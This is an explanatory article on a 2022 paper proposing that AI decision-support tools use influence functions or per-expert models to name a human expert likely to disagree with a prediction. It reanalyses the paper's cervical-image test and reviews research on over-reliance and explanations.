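# Influence-driven second opinions: De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski on whom to ask when an AI prediction may be wrong

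## The problem: an AI prediction that the expert cannot question

*Doubting AI Predictions* is a short paper about what a person can do when an AI tool's prediction may be wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Alexandra Chouldechova and Artur Dubrawski posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 29 April 2022 for a workshop on Trust and Reliance in AI-Human Teams at CHI 2022, a large conference on human-computer interaction. They propose that an AI tool should estimate whether any available human expert would disagree with its prediction and, if so, name one who would. The person deciding the case can then ask that expert for a second opinion, which here means a further judgement from a human expert after the tool has given its prediction.

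Chouldechova and Dubrawski supervised De-Arteaga's doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. De-Arteaga is now an associate professor at the business school Esade. Dubrawski is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, and Chouldechova is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, on leave from Carnegie Mellon according to the University of Washington's *Alexandra Chouldechova* page.

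### What a pooled model leaves out

A radiologist might read a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, alongside an AI tool's recommendation on whether to recall the patient for more tests. The radiologist makes the decision and is responsible for it. The tool learned from old mammograms, each labelled with the judgement of whoever read it at the time, so it predicts how a radiologist would judge the image rather than whether the patient has cancer. The archive may not record which patients turned out to have cancer.

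The tool first estimates the probability that a radiologist would recall the patient. It then compares this predicted probability with a decision threshold to give a yes (1) or a no (0). With a threshold of 0.5, a mammogram at 0.7 gets a yes and one at 0.3 gets a no.

The simplest way to build such a tool is to train one model, called a pooled model, on all the experts' past judgements without regard to who made them. *Doubting AI Predictions* objects that the experts' different perspectives are then lost in a single "monolithic" recommendation.

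A little arithmetic shows how. Write p_j(x) for the chance that expert j would answer yes on a case x, and w_j(x) for the share of cases like x that expert j labelled. A pooled model that has learned its data well will predict roughly the weighted average

p(x) = w_1(x)·p_1(x) + w_2(x)·p_2(x) + … + w_n(x)·p_n(x).

Suppose ten radiologists at one hospital have each read a tenth of the mammograms that show a certain faint cluster of calcium specks. Three of them always recall these patients and seven never do. The pooled model predicts 0.3, so the tool's output is "no recall." At a second hospital, all ten radiologists find the specks ambiguous, and each recalls three such patients in ten. The prediction is again 0.3, so a radiologist sees the same output at both hospitals, even though the choice of colleague for a second opinion matters a great deal at the first and hardly at all at the second.

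A radiologist who read half of the archive also counts for half of the average, however good or bad those readings were. And if each image has only one reading, nobody can find the disagreement by searching for images with conflicting labels, because the radiologists who disagree read different images.

AI tools often give users an uncertainty score, which measures how far the prediction is from a firm yes or no. In the example, any score computed from the 0.3 is the same in both hospitals. It may prompt the radiologist to take more care, but it doesn't show whether some colleagues would read the image differently, or which ones.

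### Over-reliance, under-reliance and explanations

A person who receives an AI prediction can err by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). A tool that makes people more sceptical of all predictions will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so designers want people to override the AI only when it is wrong.

Over-reliance can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was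 correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These aren't rates for ordinary practice, since the AI product was fictitious and the experimenters chose its error rate, but wrong suggestions clearly made both groups less accurate.

The usual remedy is to explain the prediction, for example by highlighting the parts of the input that affected it most, in the hope that users will notice bad reasons. *Doubting AI Predictions* seeks an alternative, arguing that explanations may themselves lead to over-reliance. For this claim it cites an unrelated paper on selective labels (data in which the outcome is known only for some decisions), so the claim needs support from another source.

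Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) later ran one of the more careful tests, reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 600 lay people online and asked each of them to judge from 14 short biographies whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while a second also saw highlights on the job-related words behind the prediction, such as "research". A third group saw highlights from a different model, which gave the same recommendations but relied on gendered words, such as pronouns and "husband". The AI was wrong on six of the 14 biographies, always in line with the stereotype, classifying women professors as teachers and men teachers as professors. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

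Participants' accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with the job-related highlights and 58.0% with the gendered ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Eight of the AI's 14 recommendations were correct, so a person who accepted all of them would have scored 57.1%, and no group did much better than that.

Participants who saw gendered highlights overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related ones, Gallaga reported in *When Should Humans Override AI?* for the University of Texas. But they overrode more of the correct recommendations as well as more of the incorrect ones. Participants who thought the AI's procedures least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought them fairest, while the ratio of helpful to harmful overrides stayed about the same. The gendered highlights produced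 more under-reliance than no explanation did (p = 0.012). The job-related highlights may have produced slightly more over-reliance, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.097).

A study of medical students gave a result closer to the original worry. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 students work through 15 diagnostic cases each, with advice from the language model GPT-4 that was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. Weighted by how often the advice was right, the net gain is about 1.9 points. Khanna and colleagues report a net gain of 3.2, which is about the weighted benefit before subtracting the loss. Some students received the advice as a set of probabilities instead of a single diagnosis. Explanations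 made that form of advice too persuasive as well, which is a reason to doubt that uncertainty scores alone would solve the problem.

Averaged over many experiments, explanations seem to have little effect on accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. Adding an explanation to an AI prediction improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the improvement was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Haag measured accuracy, however, which can hide a change in how much people rely on the AI. If an explanation makes people accept more advice from a good AI, their accuracy goes up even though they are no better at spotting its errors.

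Explanations may help when users also get feedback on the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies to see when a person with an AI did better than whichever of the two was better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, it did better by 0.30, but that estimate rests on only 24 results and its uncertainty interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between them could be responsible. If Berger and colleagues are right, the needed feedback would be hard to provide in the setting of *Doubting AI Predictions*, because when the thing to predict is an expert's judgement, there is often no independent right answer to show the user afterwards.

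Experiments from 2026 are still split on whether explanations help people use AI advice well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often, and an exploratory analysis traced much of the increase to cases where the AI was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, an estimate that only just reached statistical significance, with no measurable drop in people's willingness to override bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, reports that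 explanations helped clinicians accept good recommendations and reject bad ones in some studies, but were associated with over-reliance in others, particularly when clinicians found them very reassuring.

The evidence therefore supports the wording "may lead to over-reliance" but not the stronger "leads to over-reliance". The more consistent problem is that people seldom get much better at telling the AI's good predictions from its bad ones.

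### When people do catch the errors

De-Arteaga and Chouldechova already had evidence from real decisions that people can sometimes do this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. A glitch then fed some wrong inputs into the model, often zeros where the records held something else, and for a time workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. Most errors were small. The researchers recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did.

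After the tool arrived, workers' decisions followed the risk scores more closely than before, but not blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, and around 30% otherwise. At the top of the scale, the tool marked some calls as mandatory investigations, which workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all calls with this mark, and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Elsewhere on the scale, they showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high.

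Agreeing with the recalculated score doesn't prove a worker right, because that score comes from the same model. The visits to families provide some further evidence. In that same 11-to-15 band, the agency opened a case after more than half of the investigated calls whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, because the study was retrospective, but they suggested some likely reasons. The workers heard the call themselves and could still open the records, which held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The score came without an explanation, and the researchers were unsure whether that helped or hurt. An explanation might have exposed the glitch, or it might have discouraged workers from looking at the original data.

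The radiologist with the mammogram is in a weaker position, because the tool's prediction is based on the same image and there may be no other information to check it against. But the hospital has other radiologists. People in organisations already commonly ask colleagues who are likely to see a case differently, and *Doubting AI Predictions* builds on this practice.

This raises the questions of whom to ask for a second opinion and which cases are worth an expert's time. A colleague who would read the image just as the pooled model does adds little, so the paper offers two rules for choosing whom to ask. One uses each expert's record of judgements, and the other uses each expert's influence on the pooled model, which an earlier paper from the same group, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), had proposed estimating. Maithra Raghu and colleagues had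 already studied the second question for medical images.

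## How the two methods choose an expert

Both methods work from records that many organisations already keep. For each past case, the records hold features (measurements taken from an image, for example), a yes-or-no judgement, and the name of the expert who made it. One judgement per case is enough, so the experts need not have looked at the same cases. After the tool gives its answer on a new case, the method selects one expert to ask, though the stricter versions may select nobody.

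Both methods can also run on these records when the tool predicts something other than what a pooled model does, such as whether the patient has cancer. But influence then describes the experts' effect on a separate model and has no direct link to the tool's answer.

### One model for each expert

The simpler method trains a separate model on each expert's past judgements. Expert j's model gives a probability, f_j(x), that expert j would answer yes on case x. The method chooses the expert with the lowest f_j(x) if the tool's answer is yes, and the expert with the highest if it is no.

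This rule always selects an expert, even when every expert is likely to agree with the tool. Suppose the tool's answer is yes, and the models of three experts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 that they would say yes. The rule selects the expert at 0.6, who will probably also say yes. The stricter rule selects only from experts whose probability falls on the other side of the tool's decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it selects no one in this example because all three probabilities are above 0.5.

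The individual models have to be calibrated, meaning that when a model gives a probability of 0.3, the expert answers yes in about 30% of such cases. Otherwise the method would keep choosing the expert whose model gave the most exaggerated probabilities.

The stricter rule gives the desired result for the two hospitals with the faint calcium specks, where the tool's answer is no. At the first hospital, the individual models give nearly 1 for three of the radiologists, so the rule selects one of them. At the second, every individual model gives about 0.3, so the rule selects nobody.

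### Influence on the pooled model

The other method keeps the single pooled model and calculates how its prediction would change if one expert's past judgements counted for slightly more.

This idea has a long history in statistics. Analysts often tested how much a model depended on a case by deleting the case and refitting. In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) proposed changing the case's weight slightly instead, and showed that two cases can matter equally when deleted but very differently when reweighted. Cook's measure describes how sensitive the fit is, but not the direction of the change. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used the same kind of calculation to trace a machine-learning model's error on a test case back to individual training cases.

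De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova made two changes in the companion paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (revised 2024). They reweighted all of one expert's cases together, and they tracked the predicted probability, which can go up or down.

The derivation is short. Let L_i(θ) be the loss on past case i, a number that is larger the worse the model with parameters θ predicts the recorded judgement. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that make the total loss as small as possible. Now give every case that expert j labelled a weight of 1 + ε and leave the others at 1. Training then minimises

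Σ L_i(θ) + ε · Σ_j L_i(θ),

where Σ runs over all cases and Σ_j over expert j's cases only. At the minimum the slope is zero:

Σ ∇L_i(θ) + ε · Σ_j ∇L_i(θ) = 0.

The solution θ depends on ε. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + G_j = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹G_j.

Here G_j is the sum of the loss gradients ∇L_i(θ̂) over expert j's cases, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The chain rule turns this change in the parameters into a change in the prediction p(x):

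I_j(x) = −∇p(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ G_j.

This is the influence of expert j on case x. G_j measures how expert j's judgements would move the parameters away from the values fitted to everyone's judgements. H⁻¹ accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains the parameters, so expert j's judgements have a larger effect in directions where the constraint is weak. The gradient ∇p(x) converts the change in the parameters into a change in the prediction for x.

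For logistic regression, the model in the paper's test, the formula becomes easier to read. With d_i for the recorded judgement (1 or 0), p_i for the pooled prediction on past case i, and x_i for its features,

I_j(x) = p(x)(1 − p(x)) · Σ_j (d_i − p_i) · xᵀH⁻¹x_i.

Each of the expert's past cases contributes a surprise, d_i − p_i, multiplied by a measure of its relevance to the new case. An expert who answered yes on relevant cases where the model predicted no will have a positive influence.

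The relevance term measures more than similarity. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H⁻¹ out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise another 7, but including it showed that many of those images made the model less confident.

If the tool's answer is yes, the method selects the expert with the most negative influence; if the answer is no, it selects the expert with the most positive influence. The stricter version selects that expert only if their influence opposes the tool's answer. The expert at the other end of the ranking can be chosen instead to find a colleague who would argue for the tool's answer.

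### A worked example

The smallest possible pooled model has only an intercept, so it predicts the same probability for every case. If experts A, B and C each judge the quality of 10 images and answer "good" 9, 7 and 2 times, the pooled probability of "good" is 18/30 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool's answer is "good".

In this model the formula reduces to the number of times an expert answered "good", minus the number the pooled model predicts for that expert, divided by the total number of cases. The pooled model predicts 6 for each expert, so the influences are:

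- A: (9 − 6)/30 = +0.10
- B: (7 − 6)/30 = +0.033
- C: (2 − 6)/30 = −0.133

The method selects C. If the weight of each of C's judgements rises from 1 to 1.1, the influence implies that the probability will fall by 0.1 × 0.133, from 0.6 to 0.5867. Refitting the model confirms this, giving a probability of (9 + 7 + 2.2)/(10 + 10 + 11) = 0.5871.

The match is worse for large changes. Removing C's judgements changes their weight by −1, so the influence predicts a rise to 0.733, but the true value without C is 16/20 = 0.8. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that influence functions often get the general pattern right but, as in this example, significantly underestimate the effect of removing data.

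Ranking experts requires only the right order, and the evidence on order is more favorable. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared the predicted and actual effects of removing large groups of training cases from several real datasets. They found that the two correlated well even where the predicted sizes were far off, but they also showed theoretically that this need not hold in general.

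Three further properties follow from the formula, though *Doubting AI Predictions* does not derive them.

### Somebody is almost always opposed

The influences of A, B and C must add up to zero. Training stops where the gradients of all the cases sum to zero, and each case belongs to one expert, so G_1 + G_2 + … + G_k = 0. Each expert's influence is the same linear function of that expert's term, so the influences also sum to zero on every case. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative.

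The stricter version of the influence rule is therefore not very strict. Suppose each of the ten radiologists at the second hospital has read 100 mammograms with the faint specks. By luck, one recalled 33 patients, another recalled 27, and the rest recalled 30 each. A pooled model fitted to these mammograms predicts 0.3, and the tool's answer is no. The radiologist with 33 recalls has an influence of +0.003, so the stricter influence rule selects that radiologist, who will probably agree with the tool. The stricter rule for individual models selects nobody, because 0.33 is well below 0.5.

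The influence method needs a minimum size for an influence, as well as its sign, to decide when a second opinion is worth asking for. *Doubting AI Predictions* allows for such a minimum but does not propose a value. In models that penalize large coefficients, the influences no longer cancel exactly, though they nearly do if the penalty is light.

### Busy experts count for more

Influence is a sum over an expert's past cases, so its size tends to grow with the number of cases. Suppose expert D answered "good" on 70 of 100 images, E on 50 of 100, and F on 1 of 10. The pooled probability of "good" is 121/210, or about 0.58, so the tool answers "good". The influences are +0.059 for D, −0.036 for E and −0.023 for F. The rule selects E, who disagrees with the tool half the time, over F, who disagrees nine times in ten.

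Normalised influence, which divides each expert's influence by the number of cases that expert has labelled, ranks F first. The definition in *Doubting AI Predictions* omits this division. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* starts from the same weights of 1 + ε but then divides ε by the expert's number of cases, which makes its final formula normalised. Since the 2022 paper refers readers to the companion paper for the estimation, a programmer could reasonably implement either version. The choice should have made little difference in the 2022 test, because each physician rated every image.

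The companion paper also uses the average loss instead of the total, which multiplies every expert's influence by the total number of cases and does not change their ranking. On that scale, an expert's normalised influence in the intercept-only model is their rate of "good" answers minus the pooled rate, which gives +0.12 for D, −0.08 for E and −0.48 for F.

This scale helps in choosing a minimum influence. In its experiments, the companion paper treated influence as negligible if no expert's reached 0.002. The radiologist with 33 recalls has an influence of 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03, fifteen times that, so a minimum that low would not have prevented the pointless request. A more natural minimum in this simple model is the distance from the pooled prediction to the threshold, which is 0.2 for the radiologists. The influence rule would then select only experts whose own rate is on the other side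 of the threshold, as the stricter rule for individual models does.

Normalising has a cost too. An expert with a single past judgement, "bad", would outrank even F, on almost no evidence.

### When every expert labels every case

The two methods are closely related in one situation. A Newton step, a standard way to improve a model's parameters, uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move them to where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. The step from the pooled parameters toward expert j's individual model is −H_j⁻¹G_j, where H_j is the Hessian of the loss on expert j's cases alone.

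For logistic regression without a penalty, the Hessian depends on the features and the predictions but not on the recorded judgements. If all k experts have labelled the same cases, each expert's Hessian is H_j = H/k. The Newton step is then −k·H⁻¹G_j, which is k times the parameter change in the influence formula. Ranking the experts by influence therefore gives the same order as taking one Newton step towards each individual model and ranking the resulting predictions.

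If A, B and C had all judged the same 10 images, one step from the pooled model would give probabilities of 0.84, 0.69 and 0.22, while their individual models would give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. One step won't always be this close. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that Pregibon found the approximation remarkably accurate for logistic regression in 1981, but that was for removing one case. Going from the pooled model to one expert's model means removing all the other experts' cases.

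The two methods would always rank these experts identically if there were no features, but the rankings can differ when there are many. Stopping after one step, as influence does, may even be an advantage when data are scarce. If some combination of features perfectly separates the images an expert called good from those the expert called bad, an unpenalised individual model will drive its probabilities towards 0 and 1, however few images there were, while the single step stays finite. This may partly explain why influence did better than individual models in the paper's test, which had many features and little data.

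### What the methods need

The influence formula requires a twice-differentiable loss, so it works for logistic regression and many neural networks but not for ordinary decision trees. It also requires an invertible Hessian. If two features carry the same information, the data cannot determine their separate coefficients, and the Hessian has no inverse. The researchers dealt with this by combining correlated features beforehand in the 2022 test and by adding a small penalty in the companion paper.

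The theory also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually break both assumptions, though Koh and Liang found that influence estimates could still be informative for them.

Individual models need enough past judgements from each expert. *Doubting AI Predictions* presents influence as the solution when there are too few, which is partly right. The Hessian is estimated from all the experts' cases together. But G_j comes only from expert j's own cases, and ten judgements are still weak evidence about a person under either method.

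How cases are assigned to experts also affects the choice. Suppose one radiologist reads every mammogram from a particular clinic, and the pooled model fits each clinic separately. The model reproduces that radiologist's habits there, and giving the radiologist more weight doesn't change its predictions for the clinic. No colleague has any cases from the clinic, so every influence is zero and the stricter rule selects nobody, even if the colleagues would disagree with the radiologist. The companion paper treats negligible influence from everyone as a sign that experts are consistent, which could be a mistake here. The colleagues' individual models would still make predictions for the clinic, but only by extrapolating from other clinics.

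The same three researchers point out a more basic difficulty in *Leveraging Expert Consistency*, where they use influence to find cases on which experts agree. If a calibrated model gives a group of cases a probability above 0.95, then experts answered yes on at least about 95% of them, whatever form the model takes. A poor model will find fewer such cases, but the ones it finds are sound as long as no single expert is responsible for them. The researchers warn that using the method to identify disagreement would depend on the model having the right form, so they draw no conclusion about the remaining cases.

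*Doubting AI Predictions* uses influence for this purpose. Suppose now that A, B and C agree completely, and each calls every sharp image good and every blurry image bad. A happened to receive 9 sharp images out of 10, B received 7 and C received 2. The pooled model has no feature for sharpness, so the records, the influences and the individual models are the same as before, and both methods choose C. C will agree with the tool on a new sharp image and disagree on a blurry one, as A and B would.

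Assigning the images at random would even out the mix over time, but a missing feature can also hide real disagreement. Suppose two experts each judge five images with glare and five that are off-centre. One accepts all the images with glare and rejects all the off-centre ones, while the other does the reverse. Each answers "good" five times in ten, so both have an influence of zero in a model without features, although they disagree about both kinds of image. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for influence functions generally, where a total near zero may mean either that every case in a group has little effect or that large effects have cancelled out. A feature for glare would reveal the disagreement, but someone has to know to include it.

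## The test on cervical images

De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski tried both methods on images from colposcopy, an examination in which a physician looks at the cervix through a magnifying instrument. The images come from a public dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Quality Assessment of Digital Colposcopies* (2017), which physicians at the Hospital Universitario de Caracas in Venezuela compiled. Six of them graded the quality of every image as poor, fair, good or excellent, and the dataset reduces these grades to bad (0) and good (1). The grades do not indicate whether the patient has a disease.

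The full dataset has 287 images of three kinds. The researchers used only the 98 images taken with a green filter, which makes blood vessels easier to see. Each image had six ratings, for a total of 588. On 66% of the images, at least one physician disagreed with the others.

The test is possible because each image has six ratings, so a recommended colleague's rating is already on record and shows whether they disagreed with the tool. An archive with one rating per case would not allow this check. Image quality is also a matter of judgement with no independent right answer, which suits a tool that predicts what experts will say. The stakes are lower than in diagnosis, though, since a physician who doubts an image can often take another.

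### The procedure

Each image comes with 62 measurements, such as the area the cervix covers, the area lost to reflections and the average colour. For each of red, green and blue, in the cervix and in the whole image, the dataset lists the mean, the standard deviation, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the mean plus the standard deviation. The last two follow from the first two, so 12 measurements are redundant, and the Hessian would have no inverse if the model included all 62.

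The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, which replaces the measurements with uncorrelated combinations of them and keeps the combinations that vary most from image to image.

The individual models also needed the reduction. The researchers used three-fold cross-validation. They divided the images into three parts, trained the models on two and tested them on the third, and repeated this until they had tested on each part. Each physician's model therefore learned from only about 65 ratings. With about 50 independent measurements, a logistic regression can fit almost any pattern of 65 ratings perfectly, and its predicted probabilities then approach 0 or 1.

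The AI tool was the pooled model, also a logistic regression. For each test image on which the physicians disagreed, each method chose one physician. A choice succeeded if that physician's recorded rating differed from the tool's answer. Success was always possible because at least one of the six physicians had given the opposite answer to the tool's.

### A gap of five images

*Doubting AI Predictions* reports the success rates as percentages, without the number of images behind them. That number must be close to 65, which is about 66% of 98. All six percentages fit a total of 64 images, of which the tool classified 48 as good and 16 as bad. The counts in this table are inferred from that fit.

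| Tool's answer | Influence | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1) | 73% (35 of 48) | 69% (33 of 48) |
| Bad (0) | 69% (11 of 16) | 50% (8 of 16) |
| Either | 72% (46 of 64) | 64% (41 of 64) |

Influence did better by eight percentage points, or five images. Three of those five are among the 16 images that the tool labeled bad, so the large difference there, between 69% and 50%, amounts to three images.

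The paper gives no confidence intervals. A success rate of 72% on 64 images has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so its 95% interval is roughly 61% to 83%. For the individual models, the interval is roughly 52% to 76%.

Both methods were tested on the same images, so overlapping intervals don't settle the comparison. It depends on how many images each method got right that the other got wrong. The evidence for influence is strongest if it succeeded on every image where the individual models did, plus five more. Even then, if each of those five had been equally likely to favour either method, all five would have favoured the same one 1 time in 16 (p = 0.06). The evidence is weaker if each method succeeded on some images where the other failed. For example, if influence alone succeeded on ten images and the individual models alone on five, chance would produce a split at least that uneven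 about 30% of the time.

With that ten-to-five split, a study would need about 300 disputed images to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The whole dataset has only 287 images, disputed or not. Still, the same six physicians also rated the 189 images that the researchers left out, so those images could be used for a first replication with little extra work.

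These calculations treat the images as independent, which they may not be. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the images were sampled at random from videos of the examinations, and the list of variables has no patient identifier. If frames from the same examination were in both the training and test sets, both methods would look better than they are.

The evidence is firmer that choosing a physician by influence works better than choosing one at random. When six physicians disagree, they split five to one, four to two or three to three. If the tool's prediction matches the majority, or the split is even, a random choice finds a dissenter at most half the time. The prediction will sometimes match the minority, and random choice then does better, but this would have to happen often for random choice to reach 72%.

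### Who gets asked

The paper also shows the results for each physician in a figure that compares the methods with random choice. Influence spread the requests more evenly among the six physicians than the individual models did.

*Doubting AI Predictions* favors spreading requests for second opinions evenly, for the sake of both the experts' workload and the people being judged. A physician who receives most of the requests has less time for other patients. That physician's habits, good or bad, would also affect a large share of the contested cases, which would partly undo the aim of adding perspectives.

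However, an even spread doesn't show that a method chooses well. Choosing at random spreads requests more evenly than either method, and so would a method whose estimates were mostly noise. The even spread is an advantage only if the success rate holds up, and the evidence for that rate comes from the same small sample.

The researchers also hope that some experts serve disadvantaged groups better than others do, and that their method could direct cases to those experts. They did not test this, and could not have done so with the colposcopy data, because the variables describe the image and the ratings but not the patient.

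The hope also depends on a suitable expert existing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* includes simulations of emergency-room triage by 20 experts. In one, half of the experts turn down every woman for priority care. A method for finding dissenters could work there, because the other ten would object. In another, all 20 turn down every woman, so a second opinion from any of them would not help these women. Given one patient who needed priority and one who did not, a model that learned from the experts' agreement in that simulation ranked the first higher only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on hospital admissions.

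### What the test leaves out

The test counts any disagreement with the tool as a success, whether or not the chosen physician was right. A careless rater who often differs from everyone would be an excellent choice by this measure. The dataset contains a seventh label, a consensus rating, which would permit a rough check of how often the chosen physician sided with the consensus on images where the tool did not. Where the tool agreed with the consensus, a successful choice is by definition a physician who disagreed with both. That opinion may still be worth hearing, but it could also lead a user to abandon a good answer.

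The test also doesn't show whether the tool would request second opinions on the right images. The researchers scored only images on which they already knew the physicians disagreed, and that information would not be available in practice. If the tool always matched the physicians when they were unanimous, asking someone about all 98 images would have found a dissenter on 46 (47%) with influence and 41 (42%) with individual models. With either method, more than half of the requests would have returned the tool's own answer. The stricter versions of both methods are meant to avoid such requests, but these results don't show how well they do so. The counts for both methods are consistent with the same 64 images, which suggests that the researchers used the versions that always choose someone.

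On 18 of the 64 disputed images, the influence method selected a physician who agreed with the tool even though a colleague did not. These failures matter because a user who knows that the physician was chosen as the most likely to disagree may mistake the agreement for strong confirmation.

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. A stronger one would need no machine learning, because some physicians are stricter than others across the board. A hospital could ask the strictest physician whenever the tool predicts "good" and the most lenient whenever it predicts "bad", using only each physician's overall rate of "good" ratings. Ranking physicians by influence in a pooled model without features gives exactly this rule, so a comparison with it would show how much the image measurements add. The spread of requests suggests that influence did more than alternate between two people, but not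 that the extra variety improved its choices. Anyone with the public ratings could calculate the simple rule's success rate in a few minutes. If it came close to 72%, there would be little reason to use either method on data like these.

The main reason for using influence also doesn't apply to this dataset. *Doubting AI Predictions* recommends it especially for archives with one judgement per case, but here every physician rated every image.

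The researchers could have simulated the harder setting with the same images by keeping one randomly chosen rating per image for training and all six for scoring. Each physician would then have had about 11 training ratings instead of 65. This would probably have weakened the individual models more than the influence method, though the influence method would also have had only about 11 ratings per physician.

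Finally, nobody used the tool in this test, and the physicians gave their ratings for the dataset, not as second opinions. A colleague who can see the tool's answer, or who knows that a request goes to the person most likely to disagree, may judge differently from one rating images alone. A dissenting opinion is also useful only if the person deciding the case responds to it sensibly. Researchers have studied how people respond to second opinions from other sources, as in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024).

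### Larger studies since

No one appears to have published a larger test of how well these methods choose whom to ask. The group's closest work is *Leveraging Expert Consistency*, which applies influence to 46,544 calls to the Allegheny County hotline between 2010 and 2014, before the county introduced its risk tool. The data include over 800 variables and one worker's decision per call, the kind of record for which *Doubting AI Predictions* recommends influence. But *Leveraging Expert Consistency* uses influence to find calls on which the workers would agree, rather than to choose whom to ask. It then trains a risk model on the workers' decisions for those calls and on recorded outcomes for the rest.

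That model was better than one trained on outcomes alone at identifying calls that led to services for the family or to a finding that the allegations were justified. This is some evidence that influence can help find real agreement in sparse records. It cannot show whether the method would pick the right dissenter, because there is no second worker's decision to compare with the first. The researchers could have tested this in the triage simulations, because they set each expert's habits themselves, but they did not.

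A much larger study by another group is relevant to whether models can predict dissenters at all. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms to predict how individual people had rated English texts in 46 datasets, for instance for politeness or hate speech. They then examined whose ratings the algorithms predicted badly.

The algorithms predicted ratings less accurately for people who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating scale (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). With yes-or-no ratings and yes-or-no predictions, that would be 2.5 more mistakes per hundred. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. This is a problem for a second-opinion tool, because its predictions matter most for the people whom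 models tend to predict worst. The problem may be limited, since choosing a dissenter only requires ranking the experts correctly, and Lowmanstone and colleagues measured errors in the predicted ratings rather than in the ranking.

They had also expected worse predictions for people who had rated fewer texts, but found no significant effect. This may not weaken the case for influence, which is supposed to help when each expert has few ratings. Most of the algorithms learn from all raters together, so they can fill gaps in one person's record with what they learn from others, which a separate model for each physician can't do. The study was also correlational. The researchers compared people who had rated many texts with people who had rated few, and did not remove ratings to see whether predictions got worse.

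Other work on choosing among several experts has a different goal. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), the AI offers a short list of possible labels for each case, and an algorithm selects a group of people to choose from the list. A majority vote typically combines their choices. The algorithm is designed to pick the group that will classify the case most accurately, so it does not favor colleagues who are likely to disagree with the AI.

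## Other second-opinion systems and how people respond to a differing view

*Doubting AI Predictions* recommends a colleague who is likely to disagree with an AI tool. Most related systems have other aims, such as finding the cases that need a second reader or passing the decision to someone else. Few researchers have tested whether a differing view helps the person who receives it.

### Predicting which cases will divide doctors

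Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to predict which cases doctors will disagree about. A hospital could use such a model to decide when to ask for a second opinion, but not whom to ask. The cases were photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A grade of 3 or more means the patient needs a specialist. On more than 20% of the images, some doctors gave a grade of 3 or more and others gave a lower one.

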